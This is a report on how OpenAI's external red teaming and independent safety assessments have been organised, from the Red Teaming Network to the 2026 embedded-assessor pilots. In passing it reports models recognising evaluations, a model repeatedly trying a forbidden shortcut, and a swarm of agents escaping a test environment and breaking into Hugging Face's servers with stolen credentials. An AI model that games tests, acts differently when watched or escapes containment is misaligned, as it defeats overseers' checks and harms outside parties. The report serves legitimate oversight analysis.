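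Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that the questioning should start before that decision, by asking whether a problem needs AI at all, and continue until the system is retired. They distinguish immediate effects, such as a biased answer, from later ones, such as changes in users' behaviour or in the workforce. Prompt-and-answer tests can measure only immediate effects. They have not tried out their proposal, and they concede that it would be hard to coordinate and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well. Still, a company could follow much of it by studying how people use a product over months, which neither a short campaign nor an automated evaluation does.

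### Models that recognise tests

Automated evaluations rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, and that assumption has become weaker. OpenAI reported in the safety overview of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that tests will become more misleading as this continues, so similar scores from one model to the next may hide a decline.

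It can be hard to tell why a model passed a test. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the software around them. Astra never tried to use the shortcut, while an earlier model, Sol, tried most of the time. But *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra had reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. It may have avoided the shortcut because it was better behaved, or because it suspected a trap. OpenAI cautioned in a later update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

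This makes a passed test less reassuring, but a failed one is still useful. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, makes the same distinction about red teaming in general, which can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. SecureBio still found the missing refusals in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, despite the model's greater awareness of tests.

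## How independent the testers were

Ahmad and colleagues expect outside experts to reduce conflicts of interest. OpenAI makes money by releasing models, so its staff have a reason to judge a model safe enough to release. A university chemist loses nothing if a release is delayed. But in the campaigns from 2022 to 2024, OpenAI controlled nearly every part of the testers' work.

### The terms of the work

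OpenAI chose and usually paid the testers, and its staff made the decisions at every stage, from the first list of risks to the published system card. The testers had no say in whether the company released the model.

Members of the Red Teaming Network, OpenAI's standing pool of experts, worked under non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI warned applicants that projects might "remain confidential for an indefinite period". Members could still publish their other research, and OpenAI said it had published many red teaming findings itself. But it did not promise to publish any particular finding, and members had no agreed way to publish the ones it left out.

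OpenAI also decided which members to call for each project. It said it would emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns, which is a sensible way to get fresh ideas but meant that nobody in the pool could count on being asked again. A member who wanted more work therefore had a reason to stay on good terms with the company. For a researcher, early access to an unreleased model is probably a stronger incentive than a few hours' pay. There is no evidence that anyone softened a finding in order to be asked back.

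OpenAI described the Network as a complement to outside audits and did not present any of this work as an audit. The GPT-4 system card said that taking part in the red teaming did not imply endorsement of OpenAI's policies or its plans for releasing the model. This disclaimer protects the testers, but it also weakens the claim that their presence makes the results more trustworthy. If a well-known scientist is listed in the acknowledgements, readers can tell that she tested the model but not whether she thought it was ready.

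### Harm, secrecy and early access

Three of the six limitations that Ahmad and colleagues list concern the testers and the information they handle. One is that thinking like an adversary and reading disturbing material can harm testers psychologically. Ahmad and colleagues worry most about testers from marginalised groups. These testers are often best placed to recognise abuse aimed at them, so a company that recruits them for that knowledge also exposes them to more of that abuse. The paper recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent, but it does not describe what OpenAI provided in any campaign.

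OpenAI also lists information hazards as a limitation. If a tester finds a new way past a model's safeguards, a criminal could use it too. If she publishes it on launch day, anyone can try it before OpenAI has a fix, and the same method may work on other companies' models. This is a real reason for secrecy, and it would apply to a fully independent tester too.

The danger does not justify all the secrecy in the Network's terms, though. It lies in the details of the prompt and the answer, and it usually shrinks once the company has fixed the flaw. Knowing how many serious problems testers found, or that a tester thought the model was not ready, would help an attacker very little. Security researchers have long handled the same problem by reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a set period. Ahmad and colleagues recommend "responsible disclosure practices" without saying how long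 a tester should wait or who decides.

The white paper calls the remaining limitation "picking early winners". Testers often have research interests or other stakes of their own, and seeing a model early may give them an unfair advantage over rival researchers or businesses. For example, someone who knows enough about AI in medicine to test a model well may also be building a medical product on it. The Network's selection criteria included having no conflicts of interest, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's admission that testers often have outside stakes.

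The white paper does not include the testers' lack of independence from OpenAI among the six limitations it lists. It comes closest in its conclusion, which says that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways of holding someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. This is a considerable concession, because in the campaigns the paper describes, OpenAI set its own thresholds and answered to nobody outside the company for what its testers found.

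### What testers said about it

In November 2023, Nathan Labenz, a software entrepreneur and podcast host who tested GPT-4 in 2022, gave the most critical account of an OpenAI campaign. He recalled about 30 participants, only half of them engaged, and little guidance from the company. His count is lower than any published one, perhaps because he saw only an early stage of the work. He asked what conditions the model would have to meet before OpenAI released it, and got no answer.

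Worried by this, Labenz consulted people outside the company and eventually approached a member of OpenAI's board. OpenAI then removed him from the campaign. The company had a reasonable complaint, because he had discussed a confidential model with people who were not supposed to know about it. But he had gone to the board because he couldn't find out from the staff how they would decide on a release, and the terms gave testers no other way to raise such a concern.

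Labenz criticized OpenAI's testing, but he supported the release of GPT-4 and later credited the company's safety work. His account is one person's recollection, and many of the testers whom Murgia interviewed for the Financial Times thought that OpenAI had carried out a rigorous assessment. The two accounts are compatible, since a specialist could see the model improve in her own field without knowing how many other testers were active or how OpenAI would decide on a launch. Labenz's complaint is about how much testers knew of the wider project and the launch decision, which the praise in the Financial Times does not address.

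Within a week of the white paper, artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, protested publicly. On 26 November 2024, they put a tool on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that let anyone use Sora. In an open letter, they wrote that OpenAI had invited them as early testers, red teamers and creative partners, and had then used them for unpaid testing and publicity. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. OpenAI suspended access within hours and said that participation was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback.

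The letter is relevant because the protesters objected to two of the same terms, pay and control over publication. Ahmad and colleagues had just recommended fair compensation for red teamers, yet people whom OpenAI had reportedly called red teamers were working unpaid. However, the Sora programme was not a red teaming campaign of the kind the white paper describes, and the protesters were a small part of a group of several hundred.

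### Time to test

OpenAI also controls how long testers have. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024) reported in the Washington Post that the company had squeezed its own tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. In April 2025, Criddle reported in the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had only days for some evaluations, when they had previously had several months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told her that testing had revealed some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

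The reply is fair for known problems, because a rerun takes little time. It is weaker for external red teaming, which OpenAI values most when no good test exists yet. Having little time also makes outsiders more dependent on the company, since a group with a few days cannot build its own tests and will tend to start from the developer's results. OpenAI told a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. That gave them more to compare, though METR, one of the assessors, wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

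### Researchers without an invitation

All these arrangements leave out researchers the company has not invited. They can test a released product, but the usual terms of service forbid attempts to get past the safeguards, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks losing her account or facing a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, or suspend their accounts.

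*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) also proposes ways to use what outside testers find. It calls for a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes open to a wide range of problems, and a way to send a report to every developer whose model might share the flaw. This would remove the company's control over who tests and what they look for. It would not help with unreleased models, which outsiders can only test if the developer gives them access.

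An audit could fill that gap. A company also pays its financial auditor, but it doesn't write the accounting standards or choose which accounts the auditor sees. AI has no settled equivalent. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) borrows from auditing in other high-stakes industries and proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, would publish the results. It is much easier to hold a company to a claim such as "our monitors would detect this behaviour" than to a general statement that experts tested the model.

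### The contracts of 2025

The white paper counted independence among the purposes of red teaming. By November 2025, OpenAI had tacitly corrected this by separating red teaming from independent assessment more clearly. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes red teaming as a way to stress test safeguards and supply data for evaluations. It assigns guarding against "self-confirmation" to third-party assessments, in which outside organisations apply their own methods or review OpenAI's.

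In one of these reviews, outsiders visibly influenced the company's methods. Before releasing the open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do. Outside assessors spent several weeks examining the method and recommending changes. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

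OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and said that payment never depended on the results. The contract excerpts it published gave it a good deal of control. Assessors needed written approval to publish, and OpenAI said it used this review to check confidentiality and accuracy. Anything they found using a non-public model was confidential, and each unreleased snapshot counted as a non-public model. A flaw found in an early version could therefore stay confidential after the finished model went on sale, because the public had never received that version. One excerpt also made the terms of the agreement confidential.

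### Embedded assessors

The next change followed a security failure that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials, looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do serious damage while a company is using it internally, long before release. Apollo's argument applies especially to the white paper's campaigns, because they were mostly about what customers might do with a product.

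On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before the findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

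Then, in October, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he had been told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

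Neither side has released enough information to show who is right. OpenAI did not say which information the three had mishandled, and outsiders cannot check whether Balesni's deletions were sufficient. Whoever is right, the dispute matters for outside testing because assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look. The three researchers feared that communications about their dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly, and an employee who is unsure what she may tell METR now has a strong reason to say less.

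The promised programme began on 16 November. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) describes each group's role in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, setting its own priorities. Transluce will review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

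Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, has a different role. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal supports Goodfire's independence, but it is still awkward for an assessor to work for a company that might buy it.

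Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in enough detail to compare with the earlier ones.

| | Red Teaming Network, 2023 | Outside assessors, 2025 | Transluce pilot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | OpenAI picks members and decides whom to call | OpenAI invites organisations | OpenAI picks the organisation and approves its staff |
| **Pay** | OpenAI pays for time on projects | OpenAI offers payment or free use of models; some decline | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
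| **Scope** | OpenAI defines the project | Assessors apply their own methods to an agreed risk, or review OpenAI's methods | A six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| **Access** | A new or released model | Early versions, sometimes with fewer safeguards or with the model's reasoning visible | Also selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
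| **Publication** | Non-disclosure agreement; OpenAI publishes findings as it sees fit | OpenAI must approve in writing | Transluce controls its report; OpenAI can request redactions |

The terms for publication have improved most. Transluce will report which access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can also say when redactions matter. Apollo has similar rights, and OpenAI may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication, which is reasonable while it fixes a dangerous flaw, provided the delay ends.

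Unlike Labenz, who had nowhere to take a complaint, Transluce can also go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or directly to the committee. The committee will receive Transluce's findings without redactions. It is more independent than the staff who trained the model, though it is still part of OpenAI's own structure.

Selection has hardly changed, and one restriction on publication is serious. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it isn't allowed to publish results about any such model. Outsiders have no other way to examine these models, which are the ones Apollo worries about most. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its developers, the committee will be told, but the public won't learn of it from Transluce's report.

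Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also lets OpenAI decline to confirm an inconvenient statement. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined.

Critics think this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

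Ahmad, the white paper's lead author, now leads OpenAI's work on what it calls frontier assurances. She defended the programme as giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that OpenAI's researchers use. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people. The assessors' access is much deeper than any red teamer had in 2022, though still much narrower than an employee's.

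Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing in public about the pilot's scope. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", although Apollo had announced that it would look at training, evaluations and internal use. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation. The pilot has months to run and the access may still widen, but OpenAI will decide whether it does. Apollo could object openly because its agreement lets it describe the limits on its work, a right that the Network's published terms did not include.
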